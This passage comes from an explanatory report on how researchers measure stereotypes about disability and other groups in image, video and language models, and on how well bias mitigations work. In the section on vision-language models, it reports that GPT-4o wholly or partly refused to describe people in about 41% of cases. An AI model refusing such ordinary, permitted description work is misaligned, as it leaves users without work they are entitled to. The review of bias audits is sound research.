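| Older white women | 19.62 | 11.40 | 5.45 | 0.92 |
| Older white men | 9.37 | 7.50 | 7.19 | 1.83 |
| Young white women | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Young Asian men | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.76 |

Older white women made up at most about 5% of the people in the pictures without an impairment, since a ratio of almost 20 would otherwise put their share of the mobility-impaired people above 100%. A small starting share makes a large ratio easier to reach, so the ratio does not show that most of the mobility-impaired people were older white women. Some increase in age would be realistic because mobility impairments become more common as people get older, but the near-disappearance of young people is harder to justify.

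Men and women in wheelchairs also appeared in different settings. One wheelchair group consisted mainly of elderly men with neutral expressions in parks, museums and other public places, and the other mainly of smiling elderly women, often at home or in a café.

Part of the benchmark resembles diversity injection, with prompts such as "photo of a disabled Asian person", which a rewriting rule might produce from "photo of a disabled person". Lichtenberg and colleagues report that neither added identities nor added settings greatly increased variety or removed the stereotypes. Because they gave the same models prompts with and without the extra words, this is fairly good evidence that varying race, gender and age does little to improve the portrayal of disability. But they wrote the prompts themselves, and a company's hidden rule might use different words.

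### Scoring warmth and competence

The stereotype content model predicts that observers will see disabled people as warm but incompetent. Lichtenberg and colleagues tried to measure this in the pictures:

1. They wrote phrases describing people as warm (friendly, trustworthy) or cold (selfish), and as competent (smart, confident) or incompetent (lazy, ignorant).
2. CLIP converted each phrase into an embedding.
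3. They subtracted the average embedding of the cold phrases from that of the warm phrases, then scaled the result to length 1. This gave a warmth direction, and the same steps gave a competence direction.
4. They multiplied each picture's embedding by each direction, number by number, and added up the products.

Real CLIP embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If the warm phrases average (0.8, 0.6) and the cold ones (0.2, 0.6), the difference is (0.6, 0), which scaled to length 1 gives a warmth direction of (1, 0). A picture with the embedding (0.60, 0.80) then has a warmth score of 0.60, and one with (0.28, 0.96) has a score of 0.28.

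The pictures for "mobility impaired", "disabled" and "impaired" scored lowest on both warmth and competence, especially when the prompt gave no setting. Adding an activity, such as reading a book, raised competence most. Adding an age, race or gender mainly raised warmth.

Low warmth contradicts the stereotype of disabled people as warm but incompetent. Lichtenberg and colleagues point instead to psychological tests of implicit attitudes, in which people associate disability with less warmth and less competence. That may be the right comparison, but it weakens the claim that the models reproduce human stereotypes, because either high or low warmth could count as a match.

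The score may also reflect CLIP's own associations as well as the picture. If CLIP associates wheelchairs with words for weakness, a confident scientist in a wheelchair would get a low competence score however well the generator portrayed her. One way to test for this would be to score real photographs of the same people with and without their wheelchairs. The researchers acknowledge that their automated tools have biases and that no disabled people judged the images.

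### The cheerful man in the wheelchair

Any of these measures could miss a positive stereotype. *Disability Representations* (Tevissen, 2024), a small comparison of four image models, found signs of one. It used the prompts "a disabled man" and "a disabled woman". Human annotators labelled 2,000 pictures per prompt from SDXL Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL, and 50 per prompt from each of the other models. The table shows the results for "a disabled man".

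| Model | In a wheelchair | Looks over 40 | Looks sad |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL Turbo | 99.9% | 98.7% | 52.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 98% | 92% | 62% |
| Midjourney v6 | 100% | 70% | 78% |
| DALL·E 3 | 98% | 16% | 0% |

DALL·E 3's men were younger than the other models' men and never looked sad, but 49 of the 50 were in wheelchairs. With only 50 pictures, the true rate of sadness could be as high as about 6%, which is still far below the other models' rates. DALL·E 3's women never looked sad either, and all were in wheelchairs. The contrast is weaker for women because only 9.1% of SDXL Turbo's women looked sad.

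Tevissen also noticed that DALL·E 3 often drew disabled people as exaggeratedly strong, which resembles the supercrip stereotype. A test of sadness and age alone would miss this and make the model look like a clear success. If a mitigation was responsible, it replaced pitying portrayals with admiring ones but still showed disability as wheelchair use. Tevissen did not count the strong figures, so it is unclear how typical they were.

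Tevissen suspected that hidden additions to the prompt had made DALL·E 3's pictures more varied, but said outsiders could not prove it. He also wrote that some companies were clearly forcing their models to produce positive images of disabled people, and asked whether replacing one bias with another was a solution. His pictures do not prove that any company had forced its models in this way.

### Software and human raters disagreed

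Tian and colleagues found less cheerful pictures from DALL·E 3. In July 2025 they used it and Stable Diffusion XL to generate pictures of people with depression, anxiety disorders and bipolar disorder, 100 per condition from each model. A program called BLIP answered questions about each picture's mood in a word or two, and a second program classified the answers as positive, neutral or negative.

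The software rated the overall mood negative in 99.3% of Stable Diffusion's pictures and 88.0% of DALL·E 3's. Three human raters then compared pairs of pictures, one from each model, and chose the one with the more negative mood. They chose DALL·E 3's picture 66 times and Stable Diffusion's 27 times.

All three raters judged the same 31 pairs, so their 93 choices are not independent. One rater chose DALL·E 3 in 27 pairs, and the others chose it in 19 and 20. Only the first rater's preference was statistically significant on its own. But at least two of the three raters chose DALL·E 3 in 24 of the 31 pairs. If each pair were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven in either direction would happen about once in 300 tries. The difference is therefore probably real for these pictures, though three people can't represent viewers in general.

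Tian and colleagues think the software missed the background. DALL·E 3 often placed a lone figure in a dark or muted room, and people noticed the gloom even when the face was neutral. The software's labels were also coarse, since a slightly sad picture and a desolate one both counted as negative. Both results could therefore be right if, for example, DALL·E 3 made one picture in ten cheerful and the other nine gloomier than Stable Diffusion's.

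Some sadness is to be expected in a picture of depression. The researchers' concern is that DALL·E 3 exaggerated it, and they conclude that the model widened the gap between its portrayals of mental disorders and of physical or sensory disabilities. Their own figures do not support this:

| Measure | Stable Diffusion XL | DALL·E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mental disorders: negative mood, by software | 99.3% | 88.0% |
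| Physical and sensory disabilities: negative mood, by software | 34.3% | 62.7% |
| Raters found the mental disorder picture more negative | 46 of 48 choices | 41 of 48 choices |

The software measured a gap of 65 percentage points for Stable Diffusion and 25 for DALL·E 3. The raters' choices also suggest a smaller gap for DALL·E 3, but that difference is not statistically significant. The software rated DALL·E 3's pictures of blind, deaf and mobility-impaired people more negatively than Stable Diffusion's, but found no negative emotion in the people, which is consistent with the absence of sad faces in Tevissen's pictures. The negative rating must have come from something else in the scene.

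DALL·E 3 looked better than Stable Diffusion on one measure. Tian and colleagues compared pictures of "a person with a disability" with pictures of particular disabilities. In both models, the generic pictures looked most like those of mobility impairment. On a similarity scale where identical pictures score 1, mobility impairment scored higher than blindness and deafness by an average of about 0.09 in Stable Diffusion and 0.05 in DALL·E 3.

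### Why these comparisons can't isolate mitigation

Tian and colleagues suggest that stronger mitigation may have amplified stereotypes in DALL·E 3, but images from a different model can't show what DALL·E 3 would have generated without its mitigations.

Raters chose DALL·E 3's pictures as gloomier than Stable Diffusion's 66 times out of 93, but this does not show whether DALL·E 3's mitigations improved its portrayals or made them worse. OpenAI could find out by switching off the mitigations and having the raters repeat the comparison. If they then chose DALL·E 3 as gloomier 80 times, the mitigations had improved its portrayals, whereas a figure of 40 would mean they had made them worse.

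DALL·E 3's prompt rewriting makes the comparison even harder to interpret. Even without instructions about diversity, the rewriting might add an unlit room and a rainy window to "Photo of a person with depression". Tian and colleagues describe DALL·E 3's scenes as richer and more detailed, which is as consistent with this explanation as with theirs.

Tevissen's comparison has the same weakness despite including four models. Only DALL·E 3 avoided sadness entirely, so anything peculiar to that model could explain the difference, including the style of its training pictures. INCLUDE-BENCH covers many more models, but it doesn't compare any of them with and without the developer's mitigations. The wheelchairs in its images show that current models still produce the stereotype, whatever their developers have tried.

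### Sora's motionless wheelchairs

Tests of video generators can also check how people are shown moving. WIRED tested OpenAI's video generator for *OpenAI’s Sora Is Plagued by Sexist, Racist, and Ableist Biases* (2025) by making ten videos from each of 25 short prompts. All ten videos for "A disabled person" showed someone in a wheelchair, and none of the wheelchairs moved. Amy Gaeta, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, connected this to the trope of disabled people being stuck in place while the world moves around them.

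Sora also gave each video a title, and the titles often called the disabled person "inspiring" or "empowering". The people in the videos were doing nothing remarkable, so this praise is close to what Stella Young called inspiration porn. The titles had a different problem from the videos. Counting wheelchairs would not have detected it, and a sentiment test would have rated the titles as positive.

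Ten videos are too few to estimate precisely how often Sora shows wheelchairs. Even if it showed them only 74% of the time, about 5% of ten-video tests would have one in every video. The result still shows that the stereotype was easy to produce.

Nobody in the videos from open-ended prompts was visibly disabled, although half of the men in the videos of "A political leader" had darker skin. This difference could arise because OpenAI worked harder on skin colour than on disability, or because of Sora's training data. OpenAI told WIRED that it researches changes to training data and user prompts to reduce bias, but declined to give details. In its published account of Sora's safety, OpenAI warned that overcorrections could be equally harmful. WIRED had no version of Sora without mitigations for comparison, so its tests cannot show whether a mitigation caused the wheelchairs or the flattering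 titles.

### Praise and doubt in hiring dialogues

Text can show more of what a model associates with disability, because characters can give reasons. For *ABLEIST*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) had six language models write conversations between two hiring managers about a job candidate. The candidates were 35 years old and had five years' experience as a teacher or software developer. Most were blind or had autism or cerebral palsy, and some profiles also gave a gender, nationality or caste. Each model wrote five conversations for each of 47 profiles in each job, for a total of 2,820.

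The researchers worked with four experts who had experienced disability to define eight kinds of harm. They labelled 165 conversations by hand, and GPT-5 labelled the rest. The table shows how common each harm was on average across the six models.

| Harm | What counts | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Technoableism | Treating technology as the way to "fix" a disability | 92% |
| One-size-fits-all ableism | Assuming that everyone with a disability is alike | 90% |
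| Ability saviorism | Offering help without evidence that the candidate needs it | 90% |
| Anticipated ableism | Worrying about what parents or clients will think | 82% |
| Infantilization | Doubting the candidate's competence or independence | 71% |
| Superhumanization | Attributing extraordinary abilities to an identity | 66% |
| Tokenism | Valuing the candidate mainly for diversity goals | 65% |
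| Inspiration porn | Admiring the candidate only for an identity | 46% |

At least one harm appeared in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled candidates, compared with 43.3% of those about a baseline candidate with no disability. The last three harms in the table are forms of praise, and they often appeared alongside doubt. A manager might say that a blind teacher would inspire the pupils, then ask how the teacher would supervise them.

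The praise depended on the disability and the job. Candidates with autism received the most superhumanization, including a suggestion that one might write code without bugs. Teachers received more inspiration porn than software developers did. Tokenism was more common when a disabled candidate was transgender rather than a man, or Dalit (from a caste group that faces severe discrimination in India) rather than Brahmin.

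Phutane and colleagues report that tokenism, anticipated ableism and inspiration porn rose by 40 to 58 times when the candidate had a disability. These multiples are less reliable than the shares in the table, because the baseline was only 60 conversations. If one of those had contained tokenism, a 58-fold rise would mean that 97% of the conversations about candidates with only a disability contained it. The overall average was 65%, and adding other marginalised identities tended to increase that share. The baseline count for tokenism was therefore probably zero, in which case no meaningful multiple exists.

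In the 99.7% figure, a conversation counts as harmful if either manager expressed at least one of the eight harms, even if the other manager immediately rejected it. A low rate for each harm can therefore produce a much higher overall rate. If each harm appeared independently in only 7% of conversations, 44% would contain at least one, about the same as the baseline. GPT-5's labels were also imperfect, especially for anticipated ableism and one-size-fits-all ableism.

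The researchers designed the prompts to emphasize identity. The profile listed the disability on its own line and gave almost no other information about the candidate, but the model had to write an elaborate discussion. Real applications contain much more to discuss. The baseline profile also mentioned disability, listing it as "none". Some models responded that this would save money on accommodations, which counted as a harm.

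The models and most of the prompt stayed the same, which is strong evidence that naming a disability caused much of the increase. The evidence that mitigation contributed is far weaker. A model might learn to make remarks about improving a company's diversity from training meant to make it fair, but Phutane and colleagues did not test versions without that training. The models could also have learned these remarks from corporate websites.

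The experiment shows that output filters can miss problems in how disability is portrayed. The researchers ran the conversations through four widely used detectors of toxic or harmful language, including OpenAI's moderation tool and Google's Perspective API. None gave any conversation a score above 0.3, the threshold for flagging it. A developer who used these detectors to measure progress would see no flagged conversations before or after any mitigation.

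### A mitigation aimed at disability

Work on disability-specific fixes for image generators is still early. *Terms of Care* (Choksi, Huda and colleagues, 2026) describes three datasets from organisations representing people with dwarfism or vision impairments, each with 400 annotated photographs for training and testing AI. Such datasets seem to be needed, since two disability experts who reviewed pictures from 662 prompts found higher rates of defects for dwarfism, blindness and low vision. But Choksi and colleagues study how the organisations can license their photographs, not whether training on them improves a generator.

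A more direct test exists for models that describe pictures instead of generating them. Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026), in *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, gave 15 models the same 200 synthetic pictures of people. One prompt asked for a description of the person, and nine others added that the person might have a particular kind of disability. A language model compared each pair of descriptions to find claims the picture did not support.

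In one example, a model described a person at a computer in a tidy office as withdrawn and tense only after the prompt mentioned a mental health condition, even though the picture was the same.

The researchers then added instructions meant to prevent such claims and ran the test again. The table shows unsupported claims and how often a description's "regard" fell by at least 5% when the prompt mentioned a disability. Regard is a software measure of how respectfully a text treats a person.

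| Model | Unsupported claims, before | After | Lower regard, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 94% | 32% | 77% | 68% |
| Aya Vision | 75% | 12% | 92% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41% | 1% | 83% | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39% | 4% | 91% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 0% | 79% | 79% |

The same models described the same pictures with and without the new instructions, so the instructions almost certainly caused the improvement. Stereotypes, which had appeared in up to 10% of descriptions, fell to nearly zero in all 15 models. Regard improved much less, and mentioning a disability still lowered it in 47% to 84% of cases, depending on the model. A developer who looked only at the stereotype score would therefore think the problem was solved.

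GPT-4o had a low rate of unsupported claims because it wholly or partly refused to describe the person in about 41% of cases, both before and after the mitigation. GPT-4o mini's refusals appeared to rise from 22% to 41%, but its results after mitigation are almost identical to GPT-4o's on every measure, which suggests an error in the table.

Panda and colleagues also retrained two small models on pairs of descriptions. When the judging model found a problem in a description written with a disability in mind, the training treated the neutral description as the better answer. This worked better than instructions alone. But the same judging model chose the training pairs and scored the results, so the retrained models may partly have learned to write descriptions that this model scores highly.

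Both mitigations teach a model to describe a person as if the prompt hadn't mentioned a disability. That is right for these pictures, because only the prompt indicated a disability. It could be wrong for a photograph of a woman reading a Braille menu, where leaving out the Braille would make the description less accurate. The researchers did not test pictures with visible signs of disability, so their results can't show whether the models learned to avoid stereotypes or to avoid mentioning disability at all.

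## Finding stereotypes without a fixed list of groups

INCLUDE-BENCH tests seven descriptions of disability, but Lichtenberg and colleagues left out cognitive and intellectual disabilities because they are harder to see in a picture. According to the US figures they cite, 13.8% of adults have a cognitive disability, compared with 12.2% with a mobility impairment. Any test that starts from a list of groups will leave some out, and a mitigation could improve the portrayal of every listed group while giving an unlisted one a new stereotype. Several newer methods therefore look for recurring patterns in the output first, then identify which groups they concern.

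### Why no list is complete

Categories that work in one country may not work in another. FairFace, the software used in the DoFaiR benchmark, sorts faces into seven racial categories. It has no category for Roma people, who face prejudice in much of Europe. It would also label both Dalits and Brahmins "Indian", although the hiring dialogues in *ABLEIST* contained more tokenism about Dalit candidates. France restricts the collection of racial statistics, so an auditor there may have no official figures to compare with a model's output.

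Disability is even harder to list. Shari Trewin's *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (2018) argues that it differs from race and gender because disabilities take extremely varied forms and people adapt to them in different ways. Many people also keep a disability private for fear of discrimination, so the data needed to check how a group fares is often missing. An image generator can draw a wheelchair, but a person with dyslexia or chronic pain may look like anyone else, so a tester who counts visible disabilities will miss both conditions.

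Cynthia Bennett and Os Keyes doubt that treating listed groups more fairly is enough. In one case in their *What Is the Point of Fairness?* (2019), software that helps diagnose autism could work equally well for men and women and still strengthen the medical gatekeepers who decide whose autism counts. They also warn that new tools may benefit disabled people who are otherwise privileged while harming those who are unusual in several ways at once.

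In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022), the legal scholar Sandra Wachter argued that algorithms sort people into groups such as dog owners or sad teenagers, and into others that no ordinary concept describes. Discrimination law rarely protects these groups, and people may not know that they belong to one. Wachter was writing about decisions such as who gets a loan, but a generative model could also stereotype single parents or people who live in caravans. Someone working only from a list of legally protected characteristics would have no reason to look for those stereotypes.

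### How four attributes make 672 groups

Even a short list becomes unmanageable when a tester considers combinations. Seven races, three genders, four age bands and eight types of disability make:

7 × 3 × 4 × 8 = 672 groups

At 100 images per group, a tester needs 67,200 images to test one prompt, such as "a firefighter", on one model. Testing with and without a mitigation doubles that to 134,400, more than INCLUDE-BENCH collected from all 17 of its models. Labelling just the first 67,200 images at ten seconds each would take one person about 187 hours.

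A hundred images per group is also a small sample. If half the people in a group look happy, the margin of error is about ten percentage points in each direction. If the tester checks all 672 groups for a difference that is significant at the 5% level, about 34 will appear to differ by chance alone. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but requires more images to detect a real difference.

The count also leaves out religion, class and sexuality. Adding five religions would raise it to 3,360 groups. Checking two attributes at a time takes much less work, because the original four attributes make 173 pairs of values. But this can miss a stereotype that appears only when three attributes are combined, such as one about elderly Black women.

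### What fixed lists do well

A fixed list lets people compare results. Google counted the same ten skin tones for Imagen 2 and Imagen 3, so it could show that pictures of people with the two darkest tones had barely increased. If a language model had proposed new categories for each test, the results might not have been comparable.

Lists also make an audit easier to repeat and harder to manipulate. A developer who commits to a list before the test can't later report only the categories that improved. An outsider can run the same count and dispute the result. For example, Smith and colleagues cite a study that found only 8 of 43 occupations within five percentage points of US workforce figures, which anyone with the images and the statistics can check. The pass mark they recommend also needs a named quantity, because nobody can set a tolerance for a bias they haven't identified.

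Laws usually depend on named groups as well. New York City, for example, requires employers who use automated hiring tools to publish results by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. Rejected candidates can use these figures, but the law does not require results for disability, so an employer can comply without testing for bias against disabled candidates.

Smith and colleagues found that automated audits of image generators usually cover only gender and race when they examine combinations of attributes. It makes sense to keep a fixed list for measuring known problems and to use open-ended methods to find what the list lacks. Auditors can then add any pattern they find this way to the list for the next test.

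### OpenBias asks a language model what to check

*OpenBias* (2024) introduced a procedure with three stages:

1. A language model reads a set of captions, such as "a firefighter beside an engine". For each caption it proposes possible biases, a question about each one and a set of possible answers.
2. The image model under test generates pictures from the captions.
3. A vision model answers the questions about every picture, and software adds up the answers.

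The severity of a bias depends on how unevenly the answers are distributed:

Severity = 1 + (Σ p ln p) / ln k

Here k is the number of possible answers and p is the share of pictures that received each one. If 90 of 100 pictures of firefighters show men and 10 show women, the severity is 0.53. It is 0 for an even split and 1 if every picture gets the same answer. The formula treats equal shares as the target for every question, so an accurate set of pictures of the delegates of 1787, who were all men, would get the worst possible score for gender.

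The researchers compared OpenBias with the judgments of 55 people. It matched their judgments of a bias's direction 67% of the time, and its severity scores differed from theirs by 0.15 on average. This agreement is moderate, and the comparison covered only biases that the language model had already proposed. The researchers acknowledge that OpenBias may miss others.

A poor proposal can also waste the test. *MineTheGap* (Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a caption about a person holding a hot dog with onions on it. OpenBias proposed questions about the person's gender, age and activity, but the pictures showed no person these questions could apply to. It also proposed a question about the type of food, which the caption already specified.

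### TIBET compares each prompt with its alternatives

*TIBET* (Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues, 2023) starts from one prompt instead of a set of captions. GPT-3.5 lists ways the pictures might be biased, then writes alternative prompts for each. For "a philosopher", the alternatives include a Native American philosopher. The image model generates 48 pictures for the original prompt and 48 for each alternative. A vision model answers questions about the pictures, and software counts the concepts in the answers.

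The software then measures how closely the original pictures resemble each alternative:

Concept association = Σ min(w, w′) / Σ max(w, w′)

For each concept, w is its count in the original pictures and w′ its count in the alternative ones. Suppose the answers about the original pictures of philosophers mention a beard 40 times and a book 20 times. For male philosophers, the counts are 40 and 10, so the association is (40 + 10) / (40 + 20), or 0.83. For female philosophers, the counts are 0 and 30, so the association is (0 + 20) / (40 + 30), or 0.29. The original pictures are therefore much more similar to the pictures of male philosophers than to those of female philosophers.

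TIBET calculates a bias score from these associations by dividing their average distance from their mean by the largest distance possible. The score in this example is 0.55; a score of 0 would mean that the original pictures resemble every alternative equally. In the real test, Stable Diffusion 2.1's philosophers were mostly Greek, and the strongest biases concerned culture, gender and facial expression.

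TIBET tested the proposals and the scores separately. In the first test, people saw ten possible biases for each of 100 prompts, some from GPT and the rest drawn at random from other biases. They agreed with 90% of GPT's proposals. GPT had proposed 87% of the societal biases that people considered relevant, but only 54% of all the biases they considered relevant, including incidental ones such as programmers wearing glasses.

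Those figures probably overstate how much GPT can find, because participants could choose only from the ten biases they were shown. If neither GPT nor the random selection included a stereotype, nobody could count it as missed.

In the second test, people rated how biased the pictures were on societal dimensions such as gender and age. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.51 with TIBET's scores. When the researchers replaced the vision model's answers with a direct comparison of CLIP embeddings, the correlation fell to 0.07.

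The vision model gave wrong answers about 18% of the time. In simulations, random errors at this rate changed the bias scores by only 13%, because many of them cancelled out. But real errors may not be random. If a vision model consistently overlooks hearing aids, for example, analyzing more images won't correct the error.

Later methods still depend on a model to propose biases. *Open-DeBias* (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Flash to find possible biases in captions for a question-answering dataset, which produced a longer but still finite list of 52 categories. *AutoDebias* (2025) reports up to 98.7% accuracy at detecting general biases in images, with another Gemini model as the judge, but human annotators had first selected images that contained only the target biases. The result shows that the method can recognise biases people have already noticed, not that it can find ones they overlooked.

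### Concept2Concept starts from what is in the picture

In *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*, Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue that OpenBias and TIBET can detect only what their questions cover. Their method, Concept2Concept, starts with an object detector that names and locates what it recognises in each picture. Software then tracks how often each concept appears, which ones appear together, and whether a concept persists when the prompt changes.

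They used it to extend an earlier study in which focus groups had discussed images of disability. Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated 100 pictures for each of six prompts. For "a person with a disability", nearly 100% showed a wheelchair, as in the tests of disability portrayals described earlier. The other prompts produced less familiar patterns:

- People with a limb difference usually wore shorts, which drew attention to their legs. Some carried objects like tree branches, perhaps the model's attempt at crutches.
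- People with cerebral palsy were mostly young boys.
- People with a chronic illness often lay in hospital beds with their faces covered.

A tester might think to ask about wheelchairs, but would be unlikely to ask how many people were carrying branches. The researchers also found that dreadlocks often appeared alongside beanies and masks in a set of pictures made from the names of object categories. This led them to the categories "ski" and "ski mask". The pictures for "ski" showed people with particular skin tones and hairstyles instead of skis.

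Concept2Concept revealed sexualised pictures of women and girls, including child sexual abuse material, in Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of prompts and the pictures that users preferred. In the published examples, the prompts had not explicitly asked for such content. The dataset's creators took it offline after learning of the material. Developers use a score trained on Pick-a-Pic to improve image models. Post-training on such preferences could teach a generator to sexualise women even if its developer wanted only to make the pictures more appealing.

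The researchers suggest that users can steer the model away from an overused concept, for instance by telling it to avoid wheelchairs and emphasise faces. A tester should check what appears instead. If the wheelchairs disappear and nothing else indicates a disability, the mitigation has erased disabled people from the image.

Concept2Concept still depends on its detector. The researchers compared five detectors on about 3,000 images and found clear differences in what each one recognised. One with a fixed set of labels was of little use for a broad search. Detectors also identify objects better than style, so this method could miss the gloomy rooms that human raters noticed in DALL·E 3's pictures of depression.

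Some researchers derive concepts from the images instead of relying on a detector's vocabulary. *ConceptScope* (2025) trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that reconstructs image embeddings from a small number of active units. People can then look at the images that activate a unit most strongly and work out what it represents. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies this method to image generators, arguing that concepts defined by people miss trends that nobody has noticed. Researchers don't have to name a concept before the search, but someone still has to recognise a trope when it appears.

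### Measuring sameness with clusters and the Vendi score

Clustering sorts pictures by similarity without using any group labels. Using it, Lichtenberg and colleagues found a set of pictures in which people, many of them meant to be blind, wore blindfolds. But the tester has to choose the number of clusters, which was ten in that study. With fewer clusters, the blindfold pictures might have gone unnoticed in a larger group of dark portraits.

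Lichtenberg and colleagues also used the Vendi score, which measures variety without a preset number of clusters. Friedman and Dieng introduced it in *The Vendi Score* (2022), taking the idea from ecology, where researchers estimate the effective number of species in a sample. The score is exp(−Σ λ ln λ), where each eigenvalue λ is the share of the set that one independent pattern accounts for. *VendiRL* (2025) explains that these shares add up to 1 because the calculation divides the similarities by the number of pictures.

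The table gives the results for ten imaginary pictures.

| Pictures | Eigenvalues above zero | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Ten identical | 1 | 1 |
| Nine identical, one completely different | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.38 |
| Two unrelated sets of five identical pictures | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 |
| Ten completely different | Ten of 0.1 | 10 |

Real scores are usually much closer to 1 than to n, because even varied pictures of people have a lot in common. If every pair in a set of twenty pictures has a similarity of 0.8, where 1 means identical, the score is about 2.8. At 0.9, the score is about 1.8. Scores are therefore comparable only when the tester uses the same embedding model and number of pictures.

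A tester can use the score to decide where to look, but someone must still check the pictures for stereotypes. A set of passport photographs would score low because they have to look alike, but it may contain no stereotype. If a generator shows every wheelchair user on a mountain top but varies the mountain, the time of day and the clothes, the score will be high even though every picture repeats the supercrip trope. The score would also stay the same if a mitigation replaced 20 identical sad portraits with 20 identical heroic ones.

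### Searching for prompts that reveal a bias

All these methods need prompts, and a tester may choose ones that miss the problem. Cohen and colleagues therefore search for prompts automatically. A language model writes 15 prompts and, for each one, 15 variations that interpret it in different ways. The image model draws 15 pictures from each original prompt, and CLIP measures how well the pictures match the variations. If "an elderly woman scientist" is a reasonable variation of "a scientist" but no picture resembles it, the prompt gets a worse score.

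The software keeps the five worst prompts and has the language model write two changed versions of each. It adds five new prompts to make another 15, then repeats the process.

In a user study, people compared pictures from the prompts this search had found with pictures from random prompts. A majority considered the random prompt's pictures more biased in only four of 40 comparisons. The difference in scores correlated with people's choices at 0.71. In a separate test on occupations, the score's ranking correlated with the real gender majority in each job at 0.72, compared with 0.64 for OpenBias.

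Many of the discoveries were trivial, however. FLUX.1 always drew a playing dog on grass, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 always drew violets in close-up. Across all the models, the most common type of bias concerned the setting. Cohen and colleagues could direct the search towards gender, race and age by changing their instructions to the language model, but this brings back a list of categories. They also acknowledge that the language model may be biased in which variations it treats as reasonable. If it never proposes a scientist with a guide dog, the score can't penalise the image model for leaving one out.

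Prompt searches are especially useful for checking models that developers have already tried to debias. In *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2025) tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 with and without two published mitigations. They had a language model write natural-sounding prompts that didn't mention gender. As the language model wrote, classifiers that read the image model's internal activity steered it towards words that produced more men. The table shows the average share of men in the resulting pictures.

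| Source of the prompts | No mitigation | Fine-tuned text encoder | DiffLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 53% | 49% | 31% |
| Written by a language model | 69% | 59% | 44% |
| Found by the search | 91% | 76% | 67% |

The fine-tuned model looked almost perfectly balanced on prompts written by people, but the search found other prompts for which about three quarters of the people generated were men. Small details could have a large effect. Adding "with intense focus" to one prompt for a scientist raised the share of men from 65% to 95%.

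The results for DiffLens show why a tester should look at more than one set of prompts. DiffLens turned a nearly even gender split into a large majority of women on prompts written by people, but still produced mostly men on prompts found by the search. An average across the two sets could look balanced and hide both problems.

Because the search looks for the worst cases, its figures show how badly a mitigation can fail, not how often it fails. The search sometimes added little. A language model prompted for biased wording, with no feedback from the image model, reached 73% men with the fine-tuned encoder, compared with 76% for the search. With DiffLens, it reached only 46%, compared with 67% for the search. The method also needs a trained classifier for each attribute, so it can find unexpected prompts that trigger a known bias but can't discover an unlisted group.

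### Stories in ten languages

Language models need a different approach because they can express a stereotype through a character's job or education. The Marked Words method finds such patterns without a list of stereotypes, but the tester must name a default group, and "white" is a doubtful default for a story in Hindi. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) needs no default group because it compares each group with all the stories together.

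Twenty-three recent language models wrote about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt specified one fact about the main character, such as a religion or an income level, and a situation, such as going to a job interview. Three language models then read each story and recorded what the model that wrote it had added on 18 other dimensions. Native speakers translated the prompts by hand so that automatic translation would not carry over English assumptions.

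The researchers looked for details that appeared unusually often with the fixed fact. They measured this with lift:

Lift = P(detail, given the fixed fact) / P(detail in all stories)

If 20% of Jewish characters worked in finance, compared with 5% of all characters, the lift would be 4. An association had to be statistically significant and have a lift of at least 2.

This design avoids most of the multiplication that produces 672 groups. The 79 possible facts and 36 situations require only 2,844 stories per model and language. With 19 dimensions of about four values each, testing every combination would take more than 200 billion stories. But the method checks only pairs, so it could miss a stereotype that applies to Black women and not to Black people or women in general. It also records only demographic details, so it would not detect if every Black woman in the stories were resilient.

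The tests found 1,580 different associations. A panel of 247 people in the UK rated whether each one reinforced a harmful stereotype, and about 15% met the researchers' threshold. Each of the 23 models produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations. All of them linked nonbinary characters with creative work, and 12 linked Jewish characters with finance. Newer, more capable models did no better, although some of them had nearly perfect scores on the multiple-choice test BBQ.

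The language of the prompt changed the results. About half of the harmful associations that a model produced appeared in no more than two of the ten languages. In English, the models portrayed Latin American immigrants as poorly educated. The models linked rural life to illiteracy almost only in languages that the researchers associated with developing countries. A developer who tests a mitigation only in English could therefore leave many stereotypes untouched in other languages, or create new ones there without noticing.

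Le Jeune and colleagues also tested two simple mitigations. Asking for diverse and inclusive characters produced about as many harmful associations as giving no instruction, while forbidding stereotypical portrayals tended to reduce them. Since the same models wrote under all three conditions, this is good evidence that the wording of the instruction made the difference. It also suggests that a general request for diversity may do little to change the traits and roles a model gives its characters.

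The researchers then asked the same models to rate the associations, and the models' ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with those of the human panel. The models rated stereotypes about age, religion, income and education as less harmful than people did, and those about gender as slightly more harmful. The differences were small, at most about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, but they are a reason for caution about methods that use a language model to decide which biases to check. Developers have spent years training models to recognise gender bias, so the models may be least reliable on the groups that existing lists neglect.

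About 90% of the people who rated the associations were white, and all of them lived in the UK, so they may not have recognised stereotypes that matter in India or Ukraine. Le Jeune and colleagues therefore treat the number of harmful associations as a minimum. They found the associations before anyone judged them, so people from other countries can rate the same 1,580 associations, and no one needs to generate the stories again.

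## Having the people portrayed judge the results

Most of the raters in *StereoTales* were white, so they were often judging stereotypes about groups they didn't belong to. In a community evaluation, the people who judge a picture or story belong to the group it portrays. They may recognise a trope that no researcher thought to count, and they can object to a portrayal that a sentiment classifier would rate as positive.

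### From recruitment to findings

Four Google researchers, Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *AI's Regimes of Representation*, describe a community evaluation of how image models portray South Asia. It had six steps:

1. Recruit people. The researchers advertised through academic mailing lists, cultural institutions and their own professional networks. Of the 219 people who replied, they invited 52, and 36 took part: 15 who knew Pakistan well, 13 who knew India and 8 who knew Bangladesh.
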